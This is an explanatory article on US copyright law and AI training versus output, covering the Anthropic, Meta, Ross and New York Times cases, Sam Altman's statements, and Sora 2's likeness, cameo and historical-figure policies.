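# Sam Altman on copyright, AI training data and the Sora 2 opt-out reversal

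## Copyright, likeness and the difference between training and output

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has defended training AI on copyrighted work without permission. He has also promised copyright owners control over the use of their work and a share of the income. These positions can be legally compatible because copying a work to train a model and showing that work to a user are separate acts, and a company may have the right to do one but not the other.

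Training adjusts a model using a large body of text, images or video, which the developer has to copy, usually several times. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a suit by book authors against the AI company, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed a working copy of each book, a cleaned-up copy, a copy turned into numbers, and a compressed copy that, the authors argued, stayed inside the finished model. Output is what the model produces for a user afterwards, such as an answer or a video clip.

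### One video, three legal questions

Suppose a user asks a video generator for a clip of SpongeBob SquarePants talking to a living actor.

A model that can draw SpongeBob was almost certainly trained on pictures of him, and the developer copied those pictures. Whether it had the right to copy them is a question about what it did before anyone used the model, so the question would arise even if no user ever asked for SpongeBob.

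US copyright can cover distinctive fictional characters as well as the episodes they appear in, so a newly generated scene may still infringe. The rights holder would have to show that the clip is substantially similar to the protected work and that its maker had access to that work. Neither should be hard to show for SpongeBob. How the developer obtained its training data matters little here, because buying every episode on disc would not give it the right to put the character into new videos.

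Copyright does not cover the actor's face. A studio may own the films the actor appeared in, but the actor's own claim rests on laws about likeness, chiefly the right of publicity, which in many US states lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. Fair use, the main defence in copyright cases, does not apply to that claim, though a company might plead free speech. The two permissions are also separate, so the actor could still refuse if the studio licensed SpongeBob, and the actor's consent would not cover the studio's character.

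### Permission and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce and distribute it, so anyone else needs permission before copying it, unless an exception applies. The reason is largely economic. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors against the owner of Facebook, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that if other people could copy a book in ways that shrank its market, its author would have less reason to write another.

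The exception that matters for AI is fair use. OpenAI and Meta have both argued that training on unlicensed material is legal and that AI needs it to work, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) noted. Fair use is a defence, so the copier has to prove it, and judges weigh four factors together:

1. What the copier used the work for, and whether the use was commercial.
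2. What sort of work it is. Novels and cartoons get stronger protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the copier took, given what the purpose required.
4. What the copying does to the market for the work, or to its value.

Much of the argument over the first factor is about whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a different purpose or character, instead of replacing the original. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education, but use Llama, Meta's language model, for tasks such as editing an email or translating a passage. He added that training a model designed to make competing works could be less transformative. That may weaken the fair use defence for makers of video generators, whose output is often entertainment too.

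Market harm, the fourth factor, means the copying takes away sales or licence fees that copyright reserves to the owner, typically because the new product replaces the old one. Chhabria, following the Supreme Court, called it the most important factor.

Applied to the SpongeBob clip, these factors can lead to different answers for training and output. On training, the developer can argue that it copied whole episodes only to build a general tool, and that nobody watches a training set for entertainment. On output, the clip uses the character to entertain, as the cartoons do, and studios sell licences for this kind of appearance. A parody that mocked SpongeBob might still be fair use, but a clip that simply included him would be much harder to defend.

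Judges assess each use separately, so a developer that wins on training can still lose on output. Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training after noting that the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. If the outputs had infringed, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case."

### Opt-in, opt-out and the cost of silence

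Many owners will never answer a request or hear that their work has been used, so much depends on what the rule allows when an owner says nothing. Under an opt-in rule, the company must find the owner and get permission before using the work, so it can't use the work if the owner never replies. Under an opt-out rule, the company can use the work until the owner discovers the use and objects. A studio with a legal department can manage that, but an illustrator who has never heard of the tool loses control of their one successful character.

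Copyright ordinarily works as an opt-in rule, but where fair use applies, a company needs no consent and an owner's objection has no legal force. An opt-out form that a company writes for itself therefore changes less than it seems to. If the use is fair, the company did not have to offer owners a way out, and if it is not, an owner's failure to fill in the form will not normally count as permission. Legislators can set a different default. The European Union allows companies to carry out automated text and data mining commercially unless the rights holder has opted out.

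OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with an opt-out rule for copyrighted material, though it asked people to opt in before their faces could appear. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said the company was opening itself to lawsuits "in particular cases", according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025).

The companies' best argument against opt-in is that asking permission does not work at this scale, and the evidence in *Kadrey* gives it some support. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but Meta found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors held that right, and no organisation licensed it on their behalf. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta's approaches, and only one proposed a price. Meta gave up and used books from LibGen,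 an online library that offers free downloads regardless of copyright. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, submitted *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) in the copyright suits against OpenAI, in support of neither side. He goes further and argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible.

Chhabria was not persuaded. He wrote that the companies stand to earn billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and will find a way to pay for the works if they need them as badly as they claim. He added that a company that loses on fair use will often have to buy a licence rather than stop using the works. Alsup found that the man whose job at Anthropic was to obtain "all the books in the world" sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing, then let the conversations lapse.

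### Where US courts stand

Alsup ruled in the Anthropic case on 23 June 2025, and Chhabria, of the same federal district court in California, ruled in the Meta case on 25 June. Both rulings came on summary judgment, which means without a trial, on questions where the key facts were not in dispute. Both judges found for the AI company on training, but they disagreed sharply about why.

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". The authors had argued that Anthropic's models would bring an explosion of competing books. He answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from competition. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which he also allowed. But it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library, including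 books it had decided never to use for training. He held that this was not fair use and ordered a trial over it.

Anthropic instead settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval in July 2026. The Economic Times reported that Lemley had pointed to this case when he warned OpenAI about Sora 2. The comparison is limited, because the settlement covered how Anthropic acquired the books, not training itself or anything its models had shown to users.

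Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them. He feared that these works would ruin the market for, say, lesser-known biographies or ordinary romance novels. Lawyers call this market dilution, and it can happen even if the new works copy no protected sentences from the old ones. On this view, he wrote, training without permission will be illegal in many circumstances.

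Meta won anyway, because the authors had hardly raised dilution and offered no evidence of it. Chhabria called the two other arguments they relied on "clear losers". The first was that Llama could repeat text from their books word for word. Meta's expert, using prompts designed to draw out memorised text, could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. The second was that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing their books as training data. Chhabria, like Alsup, thought copyright did not entitle them to that market. He confined the ruling to the thirteen authors and added that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general. In a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly, he wrote that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects "will often win".

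Sag cites the two rulings as holdings that training a language model on books is highly transformative and fair. He is right about the outcomes, but Chhabria also used his order to advise future plaintiffs. The split between the judges matters most when output resembles an owner's work without infringing it, such as a new cartoon about a different sea creature. A studio complaining about output that shows SpongeBob himself would not need the dilution theory.

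The first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training went against the developer, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and sample answers, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that ROSS had set out to be a direct competitor and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

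ROSS lost even though its search engine showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which were free of copyright. The distinction between training and output can therefore hurt developers as well as help them, since a developer can lose over what it copied to build a product even if the product never shows protected text.

The decision's reach is disputed. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's tool "was not a generative AI", since it created no new expression, and Alsup had distinguished the lower court's ruling in the same case on that ground a year earlier. Even so, copyright lawyers expect an early test of her reasoning in the pending AI suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued that the ruling should worry generative AI companies facing such suits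 (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). From the opposite camp, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The court's emphasis on direct competition is the part most likely to carry over, because a plaintiff can make that point against a chatbot or a video generator as easily as against a search engine.

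None of these rulings binds the court that matters most to OpenAI, the one in New York where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined copyright suits against the company, including the New York Times's. New York is outside both the California district and the Third Circuit. None of the rulings concerned video, either. The California cases involved books, and the Third Circuit case involved summaries of case law.

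## Altman's defence of training against the New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, on 27 December 2023, seeking billions of dollars in damages. It alleged that the companies had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and gave examples of the chatbot repeating long passages almost word for word. It accused both companies of trying to "free-ride on The Times's massive investment in its journalism". The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) repeats that phrase and also alleges that the companies gave Times articles "particular emphasis" when building their models.

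### What Altman has said

Altman took a public position on creators' rights seven months before the suit. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how AI companies would protect and pay musicians. Altman said that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used", and that they should benefit from the technology "no matter what the law is". Blackburn then asked him to commit to not training on songwriters' work without their consent. He did not commit, and replied that Jukebox, a music model she had named, was a research release and not a product.

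In January 2024, three weeks after the Times sued, Altman said in Davos during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting that OpenAI did not need to train on the Times's data, because any one source "doesn't move the needle for us that much". On a panel later that week, he said OpenAI had wanted to pay the Times to display its journalism in ChatGPT, with links. Both remarks were about what OpenAI wanted from then on, but the suit concerns articles OpenAI had allegedly already copied.

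On 4 December 2024, at the Times's own DealBook Summit, Altman said the newspaper was on the "wrong side of history" and argued that an AI should be free to learn from what it reads, as a person learns physics from a textbook. He also said creators needed new ways to earn money, and proposed micropayments for each use. At the TED conference in April 2025, he gave an example of such a scheme, in which artists who had opted in could share the revenue when users asked for something in their name.

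In June 2025 Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, were guests at a live recording of the technology podcast *Hard Fork* in San Francisco. One of its hosts, Kevin Roose, is a Times columnist. Altman asked almost at once whether the hosts would discuss "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy", according to a news report reposted in Picciano's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman versus The New York Times*. The Times had asked the court to make OpenAI keep its users' chat logs. Altman objected that this covered private chats and logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete. "Still love The New York Times, but that one we feel strongly about," he said.

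Six months later he invited journalists and executives from the Times, The New Yorker, The Atlantic and other outlets to lunch in New York. He told them that selling AI to businesses was a major priority, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The blog's account includes no remark from him about training.

When Altman has explained what creators would be paid for, he has described output, such as an article on display or a picture in an artist's name, and has not offered a general payment for training. But OpenAI has bought licences from some publishers. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that the Associated Press announced the first such deal in 2023, and that these agreements typically pay for the right to train on a publisher's news feed or archive.

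### Needing copyrighted work but not the Times

OpenAI answered the suit in a blog post on 8 January 2024. Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* that the company called regurgitation, the word-for-word repetition of training text, a "rare bug" and said the Times may have "intentionally manipulated prompts" to produce its examples. OpenAI also said in the post that no single source mattered much to the models, a point Altman would repeat at Davos. It described training as fair use and said it let publishers opt out because that was the right thing to do.

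OpenAI wrote in evidence to a House of Lords committee, published the same month, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said that copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, and that a model limited to century-old books would not meet modern needs. In March 2025 it gave the White House a more political version of the argument, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use.

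The claim that models need copyrighted material is consistent with the claim that no single source matters much. Removing one newspaper from billions of web pages would barely change a model, even though removing every copyrighted page would ruin it.

But the combination is awkward for OpenAI in court, because if it did not need the Times, it could have left the Times out. *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports that the publishers now use this point against OpenAI. They argue that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise, and that OpenAI therefore lacked a justification for copying them under the publishers' reading of the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision. Even if OpenAI needs copyrighted work, it does not follow that it needs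 to use it without paying. And if a company could avoid paying each owner by saying that their work hardly matters, it would never have to pay anyone, however valuable the whole collection was.

OpenAI answers that the training is justified by what its models do for the public, not by its need for any particular article. It also denies singling out news, and its lawyers say in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it gathered a broad range of text because it wanted a generalist model. The publishers point to a deliberate acquisition, a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, whose licence allowed only non-commercial use. OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3, one of ChatGPT's predecessors, on that collection.

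### 24 repetitions and 10.8 million works

The other news plaintiffs in the combined case before Judge Stein are the Daily News and its sister papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment.

OpenAI's main figure measures how often ChatGPT's output repeats the publishers' articles word for word. Its expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 cases, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the two longest passages were 29 and 43 words long.

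The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 from the Times, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI replies that even the publishers' experts say it trained on only 6.3 million of the works, which leaves about 4.5 million with no evidence of copying.

The numbers are compatible because 0.00012% is a share of conversations and 10.8 million is a count of articles. A model may never repeat an article it was trained on, so multiplying the two numbers would be meaningless. If the sample is typical, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 repetitions.

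Chat logs also understate what a model has memorised, since few people ask ChatGPT to recite old news and OpenAI trains it to refuse. Both sides therefore commissioned "forced" regurgitation studies, in which experts try to make a model reproduce its training text. For example, they can supply the start of an article and let the model continue, as the Times did for its original complaint.

OpenAI's expert used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, non-public models, and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. According to OpenAI, they recovered partial text from less than 2.6% of those three plaintiffs' works, with an average of under 4.4% of each affected work.

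This percentage applies to works, so it can be converted into a rough count. The three plaintiffs together must assert at least the Times's six million works and at most about 10.8 million. A rate of 2.6% would mean between 157,000 and 281,000 works. OpenAI's figure is an upper limit, but it allows for well over 100,000 articles from which a model could repeat something, usually a small part and only under unusual conditions.

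OpenAI compares its 4.4% with the 16% of a book that experts extracted from Google Books, a search service that the Second Circuit held to be fair use. Second Circuit decisions bind Stein, so that precedent carries more weight than the Anthropic and Meta rulings from California. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) noted that the Times also wants him to rely on binding precedent. The two sides are therefore partly fighting over what the Google Books ruling means for a product that writes answers instead of displaying snippets.

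OpenAI later added a filter to block regurgitation, so older conversations may contain more copied text. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million outputs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reported that the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged repetitions in 108 million conversations. On the evidence so far, ordinary users very rarely received copied text, which is a good answer to the complaint about output but not to the one about training.

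### The dispute over readers and revenue

The publishers argue that ChatGPT takes their articles and draws away their readers. OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who compared individual users' browsing and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the sites of the Times, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis. OpenAI adds that the Times has record subscriber numbers, having passed its goal of 12 million in 2025, and that the publishers' experts criticised Goldfarb's work without measuring any loss themselves.

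The publishers' most striking figures come from Microsoft's data. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that users clicked through to Times and Daily News sites 83% to 93% less often from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. These figures compare two Microsoft products, and a reader who stops clicking through from a search page may still go straight to the Times, so they do not refute Goldfarb. His study is the better evidence so far about ChatGPT's effect. But the fourth fair use factor also covers potential markets, and the publishers argue that the defendants have to prove there was no harm.

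OpenAI's stronger argument is the legal one that even if people do get their news from ChatGPT, they are getting facts, which nobody owns. The Second Circuit held in the Google Books case that copyright generally doesn't protect against sales lost because a snippet supplied a fact. OpenAI also points out that over 95% of the Times works in the case were published before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Someone who asks a model about the 1970s is probably not using it in place of a subscription to today's newspaper.

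That last point is weaker for Browse, the ChatGPT feature that looks up current web pages. OpenAI says its use of Browse is fair because the feature extracts facts and links to its sources. It also argues that publishers who knew about Browse and did not block it gave an implied licence. Times employees discussed OpenAI's announcement of the feature in April 2023, and the newspaper took nearly a year to block it. OpenAI's argument amounts to an opt-out rule that treats silence as consent. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. OpenAI makes the implied-licence argument only for Browse, and relies on fair use for training.

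The publishers also rely on market dilution, the theory Judge Chhabria endorsed in the Meta case. They calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices, and they cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. This is more evidence than the authors offered against Meta, but it shows how cheaply someone could flood the market, not how much the Times or anyone else has lost.

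### The unsealed messages

A less redacted version of the publishers' brief became public on 17 September 2026. It opens with Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, who wrote that people would come to see the models' use of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". In another document, Hecht called it perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (Constantin, 2026) stressed that Hecht is a research scientist, not Microsoft's chief executive or a board member.

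Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from the company's products, which he called "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called its models "excellent at news". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbots had to some extent replaced visits to the original source.

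Altman said none of this, and it is not evidence of what he thought. Turley's message matters more to the case than Hecht's because it bears directly on market harm. Hecht was giving an opinion about fairness, and he worked for the other defendant.

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the position OpenAI and Microsoft both take in court, that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. OpenAI does not need to prove Turley wrong to win on this point. Its lawyers argue that if ChatGPT replaces news sites only by supplying facts, copyright offers no remedy, even for a publisher that goes out of business. But the messages make it harder to argue that nobody at OpenAI expected any harm to publishers.

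### User privacy and the deleted logs

On *Hard Fork*, Altman complained that the Times wanted evidence preserved. OpenAI gives the same account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which it updates on its website as the case proceeds. The page says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion private conversations and later 20 million. OpenAI appealed against the order to produce the 20 million, lost, and handed them over after removing identifying details.

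On 9 July 2026 the Times, the Daily News and 15 other news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). They accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they also accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, said OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence of how it trained ChatGPT "on stolen journalism".

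Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's internal use of OpenAI's models. It also says the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October 2026 after OpenAI revealed that their lawyers had helped fund it.

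The privacy argument is serious when applied to the chat logs, because people who delete a conversation reasonably expect it to disappear. But it does not apply to the accusation about search tools, because searching the training data for Times articles would not have exposed anyone's chats. If the publishers are right about the deletions, the missing logs could also affect the count of repetitions that OpenAI relies on. Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and the July motion was still pending when the parties sought summary judgment. The publishers therefore excluded their claims about ChatGPT's output from their own motion against OpenAI and asked for judgment only on how it acquired their articles and trained on them.

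### Outside support and the pending ruling

In early September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI. The Justice Department told Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Trump administration has tied its economic and national security goals to AI, Axios noted, much as OpenAI did in its submission to the White House. The department's statement does not bind the court, and the publishers asked Stein to give it no weight. They argued that it ignored both the evidence in the case and the US Copyright Office, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). The office concluded in 2025 that some commercial training goes beyond fair use.

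On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency WME backed the plaintiffs. A rival agency, CAA, filed jointly with the Human Consent Foundation without declaring a side, but Hendrix judged that their brief favours the plaintiffs because they argue that licences for AI training are workable. That contradicts the claim that AI companies cannot realistically ask permission. OpenAI's supporters included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as well as library associations and the AI companies Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI publicised this support by quoting 20 of the briefs.

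Rijo wrote on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, and OpenAI's timeline of the case listed no ruling in late November. If Stein rejects the motions, the disputed questions will go to trial.

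## Faces and deepfakes in Sora 2

OpenAI says it needs no permission to train on newspaper articles, but it promised that its video app would show a recognisable living person only if that person had agreed. Within three weeks of the launch, it had expressed regret to an actor who had never agreed to be shown, and had stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

### How cameos worked

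Sora 2, which OpenAI released on 30 September 2025, generates video with matching sound, including speech. It powered a new iPhone app called Sora, where users could make clips, rework other people's and scroll through a feed. The clips lasted ten seconds, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). The app was free, but at first OpenAI admitted only people in the US and Canada who had an invitation. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) noted that users still downloaded it a million times in less than five days.

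OpenAI built the app around the cameo, a feature it later renamed "characters". A user made a short video and audio recording inside the app, following instructions designed to stop people from enrolling someone else's face. The user then chose who could put them in videos. ForkLog listed four settings: "only me", "people I approve", "mutual followers" and "everyone". Anyone with permission could place that person in a scene by describing it.

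After giving permission, people could see every video that included their cameo, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could remove any of them or withdraw permission altogether, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). But withdrawing permission could not remove copies that someone had already downloaded and posted elsewhere. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI also restricted uploads of all video and of photos showing realistic people. Otherwise a user could have bypassed the cameo process by uploading a picture of a neighbour.

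In his launch-day blog post *Sora 2*, Altman called cameos a "surprisingly compelling new way to connect". He also admitted to "some trepidation" and wrote that "we can imagine many ways it could be used for bullying". He said OpenAI had already added safeguards against the misuse of people's likenesses in deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. He also said OpenAI would make significant changes if most users did not feel after six months that Sora had improved their lives, and would close the service if it couldn't fix the problem. The test did not cover people who appeared in videos without using the app.

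Altman set his own cameo to "everyone". ForkLog reported that the feed filled with videos of Pikachu and SpongeBob asking him to stop training AI on their images. He had agreed to appear in such clips, but the app was using the characters under an opt-out rule.

*OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* reports that, according to Altman, many people had changed their minds about the public setting because they "don't want their cameo to say offensive things". On 5 October Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that users could attach written instructions to a cameo, such as "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary".

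Instructions like these work only for uses that a person thinks of in advance. The reporter Katie Notopoulos opened her cameo to everyone and found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of such videos of women, and Notopoulos recognised them as fetish content. She had given the consent that OpenAI's rule required, but she had not agreed to anything like this. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, thought the problem looked intractable because no automatic filter could anticipate every fetish.

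### "Distinctly"

Just before the launch, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told The Wall Street Journal, "Our general approach has been to treat likeness and copyright distinctly," as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos*. Copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners opted out, while recognisable public figures could appear only if they opted in.

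One likely reason OpenAI treated faces differently from copyrighted characters is that fair use is no defence to a claim over someone's face. A fake video of a real person can also be used to defraud their relatives or wreck their reputation, which are not risks for a fictional character such as SpongeBob.

Hollywood's talent agencies did not fully trust the promise. WME told OpenAI that it was opting out all its clients. "Artists should have a choice in how they show up in the world," Chris Jacquemin, WME's chief digital officer, wrote in a memo to agents. The notice is puzzling because clients should already be excluded from an opt-in system unless they agree to take part.

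Lee and Masunaga reported a possible explanation in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*. Two unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's talks with studios and agencies before the launch said that actors would also be included unless they opted out. OpenAI disputed this and said it had always intended to give actors and other public figures control. Kwon's remark supports OpenAI's account of its public policy, but it doesn't establish what executives said in private meetings.

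Two other agencies, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency (UTA), argued that their clients had a right to be paid as well as to give or refuse permission. OpenAI's opt-in rule covered only permission. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, first attacked the opt-out rule for copyrighted works, which it said threatened the industry's "economic foundation". It objected more concretely to the use of actors' faces after one of its best-known members found his likeness in the app.

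### Bryan Cranston

During the invitation-only launch, users generated videos with the face and voice of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston without his consent. Lee and Masunaga described one clip in which a synthetic Michael Jackson takes a selfie video with Cranston.

Cranston's case exposed a gap in the design, because the model could evidently imitate him without a cameo, the recording that gave the app permission to use a person's face. It had presumably learned his appearance and voice from footage in its training data. OpenAI therefore had to enforce the opt-in rule by filtering out forbidden requests and results, and the filters failed in Cranston's case.

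Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October 2025 he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI, CAA, UTA and the Association of Talent Agents. WME was not a named signatory. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces the text. OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its guardrails, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported the expression of regret as an apology, which is a little stronger than the statement's wording. The statement does not explain what OpenAI changed technically or mention any payment to Cranston.

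Cranston said he was grateful to OpenAI for improving its guardrails. Sean Astin, the union's president, welcomed the outcome but said the policy "must be durable" and that the law should back it up. Altman said OpenAI was "deeply committed to protecting performers from the misappropriation of their voice and likeness" and would "always stand behind the rights of performers".

The signatories also declared that "consent and compensation are the foundation" of an ethical relationship between entertainment and technology. OpenAI signed the statement while arguing in the Times case that it did not need publishers' consent or have to compensate them for training on their work. The two positions are consistent only if the statement applies to a model's output and not to the recorded performances the model may have been trained on.

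### Watermarks

OpenAI did not expect its filters to catch everything. Videos downloaded from Sora carried a visible, moving watermark so that viewers elsewhere would know the footage was fake. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), each file also contained C2PA metadata, an industry-standard digital label recording where it came from, and OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to the app.

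Within about a week of the launch, websites were offering to remove the watermark. A moving mark is harder to crop out than one in a corner, but software can find it in each frame and paint over it. Peebles had already said his team was working on a "clearer and more visible" version. The hidden signals could still help OpenAI identify a clip after someone complained, but they didn't help a person scrolling past it on another platform. Without the watermark, a clip that was obviously a joke could look like evidence that the person in it had really done what it showed.

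### Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams

The opt-in rule did not cover the dead. OpenAI let users depict "historical figures" without anyone's permission. The dead could not record a cameo, so a strict version of the rule would have kept them out of Sora or required OpenAI to ask their estates.

In early October 2025, Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian and actor Robin Williams, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of her father, who died in 2014. Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., shared a news story about the appeal and wrote, "I concur concerning my father. Please stop." People of Color in Tech (2025) reported both posts, along with a similar request from Ilyasah Shabazz, a daughter of Malcolm X. Williams's complaint shows how these videos can harm relatives who never open the app.

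The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. were especially ugly. Users had made clips of him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2025). Another clip showed him wrestling Malcolm X. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused all depictions of him while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures. The pause also blocked respectful depictions, such as a re-creation of one of his speeches.

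OpenAI also announced that estates and authorised representatives of other historical figures could ask it to keep a person's likeness out of Sora, which gave Williams's family a formal way to make such a request too. But the policy was opt-out, so users could go on making videos of a person until an estate or representative asked.

### Free expression and the families

When OpenAI announced the policy, it said there were "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but that public figures or their relatives should have the final say over the use of their likeness. These principles conflict, because a family should not be able to veto a portrayal if free speech matters most, and OpenAI should ask the family before allowing one if the family has the final say.

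There is a good case for allowing depictions of the dead without their heirs' permission. Novelists, film-makers and satirists regularly depict dead people, often against the heirs' wishes. A general right of refusal would let a tyrant's descendants suppress an unflattering portrait. Families can also disagree among themselves, or care more about income than about the dead person's wishes.

A more practical explanation than free speech for why OpenAI treated the living and the dead differently is that the living can sue more easily. US law generally does not let relatives sue for defamation of the dead, and states differ on whether the right of publicity survives death. Free speech does not explain the distinction, because satire of people in power is among the most valuable kinds of speech, yet Sora's rules kept living politicians out unless they opted in. The First Amendment also did not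 oblige OpenAI to allow the King videos, because it restrains the government and not a private company's choice of what its app will make.

The families' argument is strongest against realistic footage. Viewers know that an actor in a film about King is an actor, but they may believe a convincing clip of King robbing a shop is real, particularly once someone has removed the watermark. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* quoted a statement in which Shabazz asked why developers were not acting "with the same morality, conscience, and care" they would want for their own families. A rule could have allowed plainly fictional or educational portrayals and blocked degrading imitations, but OpenAI would have had to judge each case, and its filters had already struggled with the simpler task of recognising Cranston.

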